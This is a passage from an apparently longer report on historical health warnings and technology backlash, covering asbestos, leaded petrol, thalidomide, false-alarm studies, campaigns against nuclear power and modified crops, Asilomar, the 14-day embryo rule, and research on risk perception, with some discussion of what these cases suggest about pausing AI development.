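A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and second-hand smoke. The editors concluded that in its nine historical cases of ignored health hazards there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action", and that businesses had often obstructed such action.

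### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, describes what followed. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile works in 1906. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. The government introduced dust rules the next year, but there were only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

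Evidence that asbestos causes cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998. Around 2000, Gee and Greenberg expected asbestos to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years.

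Part of the delay came from the disease, which takes 10 to 40 years to appear. Each time researchers proved that past dust levels had been deadly, factories had already become cleaner. Companies could then say that the proof no longer applied, and nobody could check that claim for another generation. A doctor told a British inquiry in 1906 that dust control had improved, and researchers were still making a similar argument in 1964.

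It would be unfair to count the whole century as avoidable delay, since the evidence of 1898 would hardly have justified a ban. Gee and Greenberg cite a better estimate from the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. That is about 1,200 for each year of delay, which is close to the yearly toll that Jarvis and his colleagues estimated for Germany's reactor closures, in a country with a fifth of the people. (Greenpeace Netherlands commissioned the Dutch study, so its assumptions may lean towards a high figure.)

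In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered, mainly because it resists fire. But American refineries were already using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, so an early ban would have cost fairly little.

Public anger helped end the delay. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after a few months' work in an asbestos plant. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. He may have been right about that, but the public had come to the right conclusion. The government responded to the programme with licensing rules and lower dust limits.

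### Leaded petrol

American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923. *Clamped in a Straitjacket* (Needleman, 1997) describes how workers who made the additive developed psychosis and several died. The deaths led to a temporary halt in production and a government conference in 1925, where many experts warned that lead from exhausts could harm the public. Public health scientists insisted that there were alternatives, which General Motors denied, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. The European Environment Agency says that an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Production resumed, and for decades almost all the research came from industry or scientists it paid.

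The backlash against leaded petrol ended too soon. Countries began phasing it out in the 1970s, about fifty years after the conference, and children's blood lead levels then fell quickly. The toll is harder to count than for asbestos because lead did a little damage to very large numbers of people. In 2021 the UN Environment Programme said that ending the use of leaded petrol worldwide would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The figure is rough, but even a tenth of it would be an enormous loss over half a century.

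### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Around 10,000 babies worldwide were born with shortened limbs or other injuries before companies withdrew it, starting in late 1961. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell it in the United States. She repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She first worried about nerve damage in adults and later asked whether the drug could harm a fetus. Seventeen affected babies were born in the United States, where doctors had handed out trial samples.

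West Germany had about 5,000 affected babies in four years of sales, and the United States had more than four times as many births. If Americans had used the drug at the average West German rate for a single year, roughly 5,000 more children would have been affected. Her refusal did little harm, because other sedatives were available.

Kelsey acted as a regulator, and there was no public campaign against the drug, so the case supports careful testing more than it supports backlash. Researchers can estimate the harm she prevented only because other countries sold the drug. If every country had refused it, thalidomide would be known, if at all, as a sedative that cautious officials had kept from patients.

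### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 editors also looked for cases where officials had taken precautions that proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none good enough to include. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched systematically for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

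Hansen and Tickner's 2013 list covers 88 alleged false alarms, drawn from published work and from interviews with academics, industry, campaigners and think tanks. For each case, the reviewers looked first for a verdict from an international scientific body, then from a national one, and only then at individual studies. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted and there was strong later evidence of safety. These totals come from adding up the verdicts in the list.

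| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

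Only two of the four genuine false alarms slowed a technology. In the other two, officials overreacted by having farmers plant extra maize in 1971, because they expected a crop disease to return, and by vaccinating 40 million Americans in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, from less than one in a million to between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000, which implies some 200 to 400 extra cases.

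Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. It stayed on sale. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, is the closest of the four to a backlash. American regulators approved no new uses for about fifteen years from the late 1960s, and many observers think it remains uncommon mainly because shoppers are reluctant to buy irradiated food. Nobody has fully estimated the resulting harm. Hansen and Tickner argue that better hygiene could have prevented the illnesses that irradiation would have, but this holds only if food companies improved their hygiene.

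### Two very different rates

Four out of 88 is 4.5%. This figure measures how often critics were right to call a warning a false alarm, not how often warnings in general prove false, because all 88 cases were on the list only after somebody had called them false alarms. Critics presumably chose their best examples, so if the verdicts are sound, the share of false alarms among all regulated risks should be even lower. The percentage also depends on how the unsettled cases are treated. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms gives 12.5%.

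A fairer sample would include warnings chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine Resources, describes a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University that used a sample close to this. Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed in 1977 and judged them again some thirty years later. He found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, a false alarm rate of 42%. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and X-rays among his cases.

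Mazur also looked for early signs of which warnings would prove true. Those that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared on their own were also right more often than those that came amid other health scares. Heavy promotion made no difference, so it is not evidence for or against a warning. One exception to the pattern is Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* turned Americans against DDT. Mazur counts her warning as true, though she was not working in a scientific institution.

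The two rates differ mostly because the reviewers judged the same kinds of case differently. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for seven alleged false alarms in their list, but they accepted none of the seven as false. They classed two as real risks (mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG) and two as unregulated. Of the other three, one was a trade-off between risks, one defined risk too narrowly, and one was unsettled.

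Cox questions the strict verdicts because Hansen and his colleagues called a risk real on the grounds that a company had contaminated its own product, that nobody knew a safe dose, or that regulators had assumed children would eat contaminated soil. None of these grounds proves that anybody was harmed. The count also depends on the burden of proof. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer, which shows how rarely scientists can establish that something is safe. A case without enough evidence counts as unsettled rather than as a false alarm.

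Mazur's rate has the opposite weakness. He counted warnings even when no regulator had acted, so some of his 13 false warnings may have frightened people without stopping anything.

### Who chose the cases

The agency's editors chose hazards they already knew were serious. Such a list can show that ignored warnings sometimes lead to disaster, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the warnings that people ignored without any harm.

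Many of the contributors had taken part in the disputes they described. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) says that authors had "substantial involvement" in their subjects, and that the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational health specialists, helped advise on topics. One of its founders was Irving Selikoff, who proved the danger to American asbestos insulation workers. David Gee, who started the project and co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had visited asbestos plants as a union safety adviser. The contributors' expertise and the review by outside experts make the individual histories more reliable, but the contributors' involvement makes the choice of cases less representative.

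The list of false alarms has its own bias. More than a quarter of the 88 cases came from one publication, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. In some cases, the council objected that people had exaggerated a very small risk or had not compared it with the product's benefits. Hansen and his colleagues tested whether the risk existed at all, so a scare about a real but small risk could deserve the council's criticism without being a false alarm by their test.

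Both lists omit products that opponents stopped early, because nobody saw what those products would have done. The missing products include useful medicines that companies abandoned in the laboratory and poisons that no country ever sold. Nobody knows which group is larger.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Hansen and Tickner give two reasons for not calling the American slowdown in nuclear construction a false alarm. The first is that nuclear plants also produce radioactive waste and expensive electricity, so accidents were not the only concern. The second is that utilities were already deferring and cancelling plants for economic reasons before the accident at Three Mile Island.

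The second reason is sound, but it concerns who caused the slowdown, not whether the fear was justified. The first reason mixes costs with health risks, because expensive electricity doesn't endanger anyone's health. More seriously, Hansen and Tickner quote the complaint that caution left the United States dependent on fossil fuels but never weigh the deaths from burning them. Their category for trade-offs between risks would have fitted nuclear power better. Even that would not have raised their count of false alarms, because they never treat a trade-off as one. So when a backlash against a real but small danger pushes people towards a much larger one, they always count the claim of a false alarm as mistaken.

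They class genetically modified organisms as unsettled. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, since some modified crops have led to resistant weeds and insects, but it extends doubts about one crop to the rest. Judging each crop separately would be fairer. Golden Rice, for example, has since passed food-safety reviews in several countries.

Counting only cases in which a regulator acted leaves out much of what public backlash does. Hansen and Tickner don't count official statements as regulation, so Japan's HPV vaccine scare might not have qualified even if every scientist agreed that the vaccine was safe.

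### Counting cases and adding up harm

Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the four they found did mainly financial harm. Four cases are too few to show how much harm a typical false alarm does, especially if a few false alarms cause most of the damage. The invented example below, with 100 mistakes of which 95 are missed warnings, shows how much that could matter.

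| Type of mistake | Number | Deaths from each | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed warning | 95 | 1,000 | 95,000 |
| Ordinary false alarm | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| False alarm that stopped a very useful technology | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

False alarms are 5% of the mistakes but cause 68% of the deaths. A reviewer who missed the last row would conclude that false alarms are rare and do little harm.

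The same arithmetic can favour precaution. If one of the 95 missed warnings had concerned a hazard as deadly as asbestos, and 400,000 people had died, the share of deaths due to false alarms would fall to 29%. In both versions, one or two of the 100 cases account for nearly all the deaths.

The largest known cases seem to support the defenders of precaution. At the UN's figure, leaded petrol would kill more people in one year than the slowdown in building nuclear plants did in 38 years, if each unbuilt reactor led to as many deaths as each reactor closed in Germany. The comparison reverses only if the much higher published estimate for nuclear power is right and public fear caused a large share of the slowdown. It also leaves out technologies that never got far enough for anyone to estimate their benefits.

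Past totals do not settle whether to act on the next warning. Suppose that acting on a true warning prevents a net harm H, and acting on a false one destroys a benefit B. With Mazur's 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, acting on all of them does more good than harm if

18 × H > 13 × B, or H > 0.72 × B.

With the 28 real risks and four false alarms that Hansen and his colleagues found, the threshold falls to 0.14 × B. The disagreement over rates therefore changes the threshold by a factor of five. The harm at stake varies far more, from about 10,000 children injured by thalidomide to perhaps a million deaths a year from leaded petrol, and the benefits of technologies vary just as widely. Someone judging a new warning should therefore put more effort into estimating H and B for that technology than into studying the record of earlier warnings.

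## Comparative histories of campaigns against technologies

German reactors, Golden Rice and Japan's HPV vaccine all met fierce opposition, but so did many technologies that spread anyway. Several researchers have compared campaigns to find out which kinds of opposition stop a technology, and how. Much of this work comes from people who want to know whether anyone could slow advanced AI and who chose their cases with that in mind.

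### Valuable technologies that people held back from

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its researchers looked for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing. Jeffrey Heninger then investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven others that the group had not examined, including airships, fracking and nanotechnology.

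AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares nuclear power in four countries. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis. The government announced its plan without a public or parliamentary debate, protests achieved little, and reactors came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after Chernobyl, and in 2011, after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new plants. Both countries had anti-nuclear movements and imported most of their fuel, so part of the difference may be that Italian opponents could force a vote.

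American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban. They stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s and built national organisations out of local fights like that one. High costs ended new construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, which Heninger attributes to stricter rules. He doesn't know whether the rules tightened because regulators had no reason to want new plants or because activists set out to slow them, so it is unclear how much of the American slowdown was due to public concern.

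Geoengineering here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists avoided the subject until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. But environmental groups blocked two proposed outdoor experiments, and most climate scientists opposed the idea, so public money was scarce. Governments say they can't use geoengineering until somebody has tested it, and opponents block the tests partly because nobody has shown that it is safe. The estimated benefit also assumes that the method works, which only tests could establish.

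In a *human challenge trial*, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally. Campaigners proposed such trials for COVID-19 in March 2020, but British researchers infected the first volunteers only a year later, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that the lack of trials led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. That looks high, because researchers first had to prepare a strain of the virus and find a safe dose, and vaccine was so scarce that earlier approval would have protected few people in the first months.

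Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws general lessons from Heninger's research. He argues that public norms are strongest when they back up an enforceable rule. A drug company that had infected volunteers without permission would have been fined and would also have lost its standing among doctors. Regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly ever for refusing something that would have worked. Limits on using a technology also slow its development, because its builders learn by building it.

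Korzekwa thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken". He also has the impression that most scientists disagree with the radiation models American regulators use, but he offers no survey to support this. His case is stronger against rules that changed during construction than against those that corrected real faults.

He acknowledges that the project's main weakness is that it is often unclear who was tempted. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, and no utility can charge for it. Pfizer might have earned nothing extra by launching its vaccine two months earlier, because the demand would have remained after the delay. If nobody stood to make much money, the cases are weaker evidence of whether norms can restrain companies that do.

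He also sees reasons to doubt that the lessons carry over to AI. A half-built nuclear plant is easy to spot, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. A norm that only reduced the number of powerful systems, as nuclear rules reduced the number of reactors, would not be enough if a single one could endanger everyone.

Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, disputes the claim that only a global police state could stop AI for long. He points out that American regulation stifled nuclear construction for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing, and that most historical pauses he knows of lasted about 50 years. One reader replied that politicians would find AI much harder to restrict than nuclear reactors, because a company can train an AI system within a year and start earning from it soon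 afterwards, while a reactor takes a decade to pay off.

### How Europeans stopped modified crops

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) compares protests against six technologies to help people decide whether to protest against AI. Harrison spent only two to four hours on each technology. A companion study of the European campaign against genetically modified crops took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians. Harrison has taken part in AI protests and says he tried to limit how much this affected his conclusions.

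European campaigners had questioned modified crops since the 1980s, but few people had heard of the technology. Opinion changed within about three years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | Modified crops reach Europe during the scare over mad cow disease |
| February 1997 | Scientists announce the cloning of Dolly the sheep |
| 1997 | Several countries ban crops that the European Union has approved |
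| March 1998 | The British supermarket chain Iceland drops modified ingredients, and its main rivals follow by spring 1999 |
| October 1998 | The EU approves its last modified crop for more than five years |
| June 1999 | Five governments say they will block new approvals |

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep had nothing to do with the safety of these crops, but Harrison thinks they mattered because they brought hostile press coverage when campaigners were already organised and could use it.

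He gives several reasons for the campaign's success. Green parties sat in coalition governments in France and Germany. National governments could set their own rules and hold up decisions for the whole EU, so the strictest countries drew the others toward stricter policies. Consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations joined the environmentalists. Campaigners talked more about injustice than about the odds of harm, with slogans such as "Monsatan" aimed at the seed company Monsanto. *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation* adds that the European Commission had promoted the crops as an economic necessity, so opponents could attack them as a symbol of free-market policy.

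Some activists destroyed field trials of genetically modified crops. Most of the attacks in Britain were secret, which suggests that the activists wanted to make research expensive rather than win publicity. Extra security for one wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The attacks did not cause all of that decline, since companies also had little reason to test crops that nobody would approve or sell.

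The best evidence on why some campaigns against genetically modified food succeeded and others failed comes from comparing Britain with the United States. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, studied two similar movements and found that the British one effectively closed the market for modified food, while the American one had a negligible effect. They attribute the difference to how each country's food industry worked. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, likewise calls industry structure a primary reason for the European campaign's success. A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own names, so campaigners could focus on a small number of companies that cared about their reputations.

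Protest also changed decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites* found that protest weakened the managers who championed biotechnology in German drug companies, divided their colleagues and made investment look riskier. Some companies then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany while others did not, depending on how they made decisions. Schurman and Munro describe in *Fighting for the Future of Food* how some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in farm biotechnology or sold off their agricultural divisions.

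The European freeze on approvals was less open-ended than its critics often suggest. According to ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had full rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Those rules were in place by late 2003, and approvals resumed the next year. No law set out the freeze. Governments brought it about by acting or failing to act on each application, so a World Trade Organization panel called it a *de facto* moratorium, according to InforMEA. The panel ruled against the EU over the delay but did not rule on whether the crops were safe, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

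Farmers did not return to modified crops after the five governments got the labels they had asked for. In 2018 farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of them in the EU, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Many voters objected to the crops themselves, and labels make a product easier to refuse.

### What Harrison thinks carries over to AI

In 2023 Harrison concluded that a protest campaign could conceivably bring about an American pause in AI development, but that it would be hard to do soon. Polls showed that the public was worried, AI companies seemed to spend less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, and small protests were already getting press coverage. The main obstacle was that no party in power wanted a pause. He also doubted that consumer boycotts would work, because AI companies were not yet relying on sales to fund their research. Some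 of this is now out of date. He valued OpenAI at about $30 billion, and the leading companies are now worth many times that and earn large revenues.

He advised campaigners to emphasise injustice, form alliances with groups such as artists, and avoid sabotaging the supply of computer chips. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes London protesters trying to build such a broad coalition.

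His comparison of six technologies includes modified crops again. For each campaign, he estimates how many percentage points protest added to the chance of the outcome. He defines protest broadly, to include open letters and lobbying by campaign groups.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's geoengineering flight cancelled, 2021 | 30–60 |
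| Europe stops approving modified crops, 1999 | 30–50 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| A British geoengineering test cancelled, 2012 | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Countries ban ozone-destroying gases, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

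These are informed guesses, and the two geoengineering projects show how he made them. Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups wrote an open letter demanding that the researchers cancel the flight. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put it on hold. The timing makes the letter the likely cause. More than 50 organisations also signed a letter against the British test, but its lead scientist said the reason for cancelling it was that some of the engineers had applied for a patent on the equipment.

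Jarvis and his colleagues attributed 1,100 deaths a year to Germany's phase-out. With Harrison's estimate of 10–30%, the earlier formula for the loss due to a backlash gives 110–330 deaths a year due to protest. The share due to public concern in general is probably larger, because Angela Merkel's government also feared losing state elections to the Greens, and people can vote against a government without joining a protest.

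Readers raised several objections to the two studies. One pointed out that Harrison had first measured protest's influence as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened without protest, which treats the outcome as certain once people protested. If protest raised the chance from 60% to 70%, this measure would give 40 points instead of 10. Harrison changed his definition, but other readers were still confused by the result.

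Another reader argued that the cases are misleading because no government had seen modified crops or refrigerants as vital to national power, and no industry had been willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. He compared AI to the railways and thought that restricting it would take a clear scientific consensus like the one on the ozone layer. Harrison replied that the public had also campaigned about the ozone layer, and that keeping German reactors open had been worth about €73 billion to their owners. The reader's argument about scale is stronger. But several governments gave up or limited nuclear weapons, which were as strategic as any technology, so strategic value doesn't make restraint impossible.

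A third reader complained that Harrison had studied how to win without saying that the campaign against modified crops was a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops, but thought that the concerns about AI were better founded. The difference matters to anyone copying the tactics, because a campaign that wins through outrage, symbolic events and pressure on shops can succeed whether or not its warning is true.

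### Asilomar

Some scientists have restricted their own work before any public campaign began. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that the gut bacteria they used might pick up genes for cancer or drug resistance and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked scientists to be more cautious in work with other animal DNA, but not to stop it.

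The letter called for scientists to wait until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Nobody had the power to enforce this, but no scientist is known to have broken the pause.

About 150 people, nearly all scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments scientists had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. They agreed to keep deferring a few kinds of experiment, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes.

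The strict part of the pause had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the country's medical research, made the precautions mandatory for the scientists it funded. An advisory committee could revise the rules, and from 1978 it relaxed them repeatedly as tests and experience suggested the danger was small. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

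The rules slowed some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the safety requirements. Genentech used a synthetic gene, which the American rules did not cover, and had bacteria making human insulin that year. Regulators approved the insulin as a medicine in 1982, and a large industry followed. No known outbreak has come from the experiments that worried Berg, so Asilomar may well have been a false alarm. If so, it did little harm, because scientists could drop each precaution when they no longer needed it.

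Critics of Asilomar object to who attended and what they discussed. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and government interact, and her colleagues have argued that this let scientists decide which risks counted. Participants said little about releasing modified organisms into fields or who would own them, the questions Europeans fought over twenty years later.

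Defenders reply that a conference on every possible consequence would have settled nothing, but events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, weaken that defence. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of residents from outside the field to study them. After several months the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Cambridge is now one of the world's centres of biotechnology.

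### The 14-day rule

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which led to its first birth in 1978, allowed scientists to study human embryos in a dish. The British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend limits. Its 1984 report proposed that no embryo be kept alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The first sign of a body plan appears at about that point, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

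The 14-day limit probably protected embryo research from tighter restrictions. In 1985 members of parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research altogether, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 Parliament made the limit law and created a regulator to license clinics and laboratories. More than a dozen countries have since adopted the limit in laws or guidelines.

IVF spread quickly, and the 14-day limit on growing embryos in the lab never affected it because doctors move embryos to the womb within about six days. The limit held back little research either, because for decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the lab for much more than a week. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on growing embryos past 14 days and recommended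 review of each proposal, along with public discussion. Britain's regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024, but only Parliament can change the law there.

The United States had no working authority to approve government-funded IVF research for 13 years. Federal rules required approval from an ethics board, but the board's term ended in 1980 and no administration replaced it. Private clinics carried on with little public research to guide them. Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and a few years later it banned federal money for research that destroys embryos.

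### Limited and blunt restraint

| Restraint | What it stopped | Condition for lifting it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Better evidence or better containment | The scientists, then a federal committee |
| 14-day rule in Britain, since 1990 | Keeping embryos past 14 days | None | Parliament |
| US funding rule for IVF, 1980–93 | All federally funded research | Approval by an ethics board | Nobody until Congress acted |
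| EU freeze on crops, 1999–2003 | All new approvals | Labelling and tracing rules | Any few governments that chose to keep blocking |
| Opposition to geoengineering tests | Almost all outdoor experiments | None agreed | Nobody in particular |

The restraints that did the least damage named a specific hazard or boundary, so everyone could see what was still allowed. It also helped if someone had both the authority and the duty to review the rule. Japan's suspension of its HPV vaccine recommendation partly met this second condition because a review panel existed, but the health ministry ignored the panel's findings for years.

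A stated condition for lifting a restriction seems to matter less than the other two features. The 14-day rule has none and did little harm. The European freeze had one, which was met, but the crops stayed out of the fields because the condition did not address the public's main objection. The most damaging condition for scientists is one they can meet only by running the forbidden experiment, as with geoengineering.

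Precise limits may also be easier to set when little is at stake. The 14-day rule banned something that nobody could yet do, the experiments that Berg's letter postponed were a small part of a young field, and no industry depended on either. Limiting a technology that already earns billions is much harder, and neither case shows that governments could do it as precisely.

### Why a few chosen cases cannot prove cause

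AI Impacts looked only for technologies that people had successfully resisted, so its list leaves out campaigns that failed, much as the European Environment Agency's list leaves out warnings that people safely ignored. Norms, a frightening accident and cautious regulators may all have been present in failed campaigns too. Harrison's list has the same gap, because the protest movements had at least partial success in every case. Asilomar and the 14-day rule are also famous partly because they ended well.

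There are also far more possible explanations than cases. Harrison alone suggests public opinion, a shocking event, allies in government, a broad coalition and local control over rules. Five features that a campaign either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The view that political allies matter most can fit the cases as well as the view that accidents do.

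The two projects are not independent evidence either, because both include nuclear power and geoengineering as cases. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an abandoned technology tends to look as though it would have failed anyway, as one of Harrison's readers pointed out. Successful campaigns can therefore be missing from everyone's list.

Pairs such as Britain and the United States, or France and Italy, are more informative because they share a technology and a period. But two countries differ in many ways, and a writer who knows the result can usually find a difference to explain it. A better test would start from an old list of controversies, as Allan Mazur's study of warnings did, and record the features of each campaign before checking whether it won.

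## Surveys and experiments on fear and trust

British supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients, and Angela Merkel's government closed nuclear reactors, partly because they expected the public to punish them if they didn't. In both cases the public saw far more danger than most experts did. Psychologists have studied such gaps since the 1970s, mainly by asking people to rate hazards, and researchers now ask similar questions about AI.

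### Deaths and dread

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccination and handguns. The groups in their study, *Rating the Risks*, were 40 people from the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students, 25 members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the others against it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the safest item.

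The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the most dangerous item on the list. The business club put it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts worried more than the others about surgery, X-rays and swimming.

The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year. The other groups' scores followed the estimates only loosely. The League members and students also estimated deaths, and they gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list for an ordinary year, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the looser match.

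Respondents worried about a disastrous year. When the researchers asked how many times higher the toll would be in such a year, almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. A US government study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of 2 million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors running. Chernobyl later gave some support to both the respondents' fears and the study's estimate, since it killed about 30 people within months but may cause tens of thousands of cancers.

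All four groups also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the danger by choice, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all nine. X-rays, which also involve radiation, scored much better. The League members' and students' ratings of dread and deadliness, together with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores.

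Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) drew on surveys covering 81 hazards, in which most of the qualities people rated could be combined into two, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

The first study had small samples, 95 lay people from one Oregon town and 15 experts, which can't represent a whole country. A group's average score is also much easier to predict than one person's. Participants rated each hazard separately and were not asked whether they would rather live near a reactor or near the coal plant that might replace it.

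### How an alarm spreads

People can live beside a frightening hazard for years without protesting. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why dangers that experts call minor sometimes provoke strong concern, and argued that the answer lies in how hazards interact with psychology, society and culture. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described one such process step by step:

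1. Something vivid happens, and journalists or campaigners keep repeating it.
2. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. The repetition therefore makes the danger seem larger.
3. Other people, who know little about the subject, take their neighbours' alarm as evidence. This is reasonable for each of them, but they may all be relying on the same few reports.
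4. People with doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree, because they don't want to look callous or foolish. Newcomers then hear only alarm and mistake it for general agreement.

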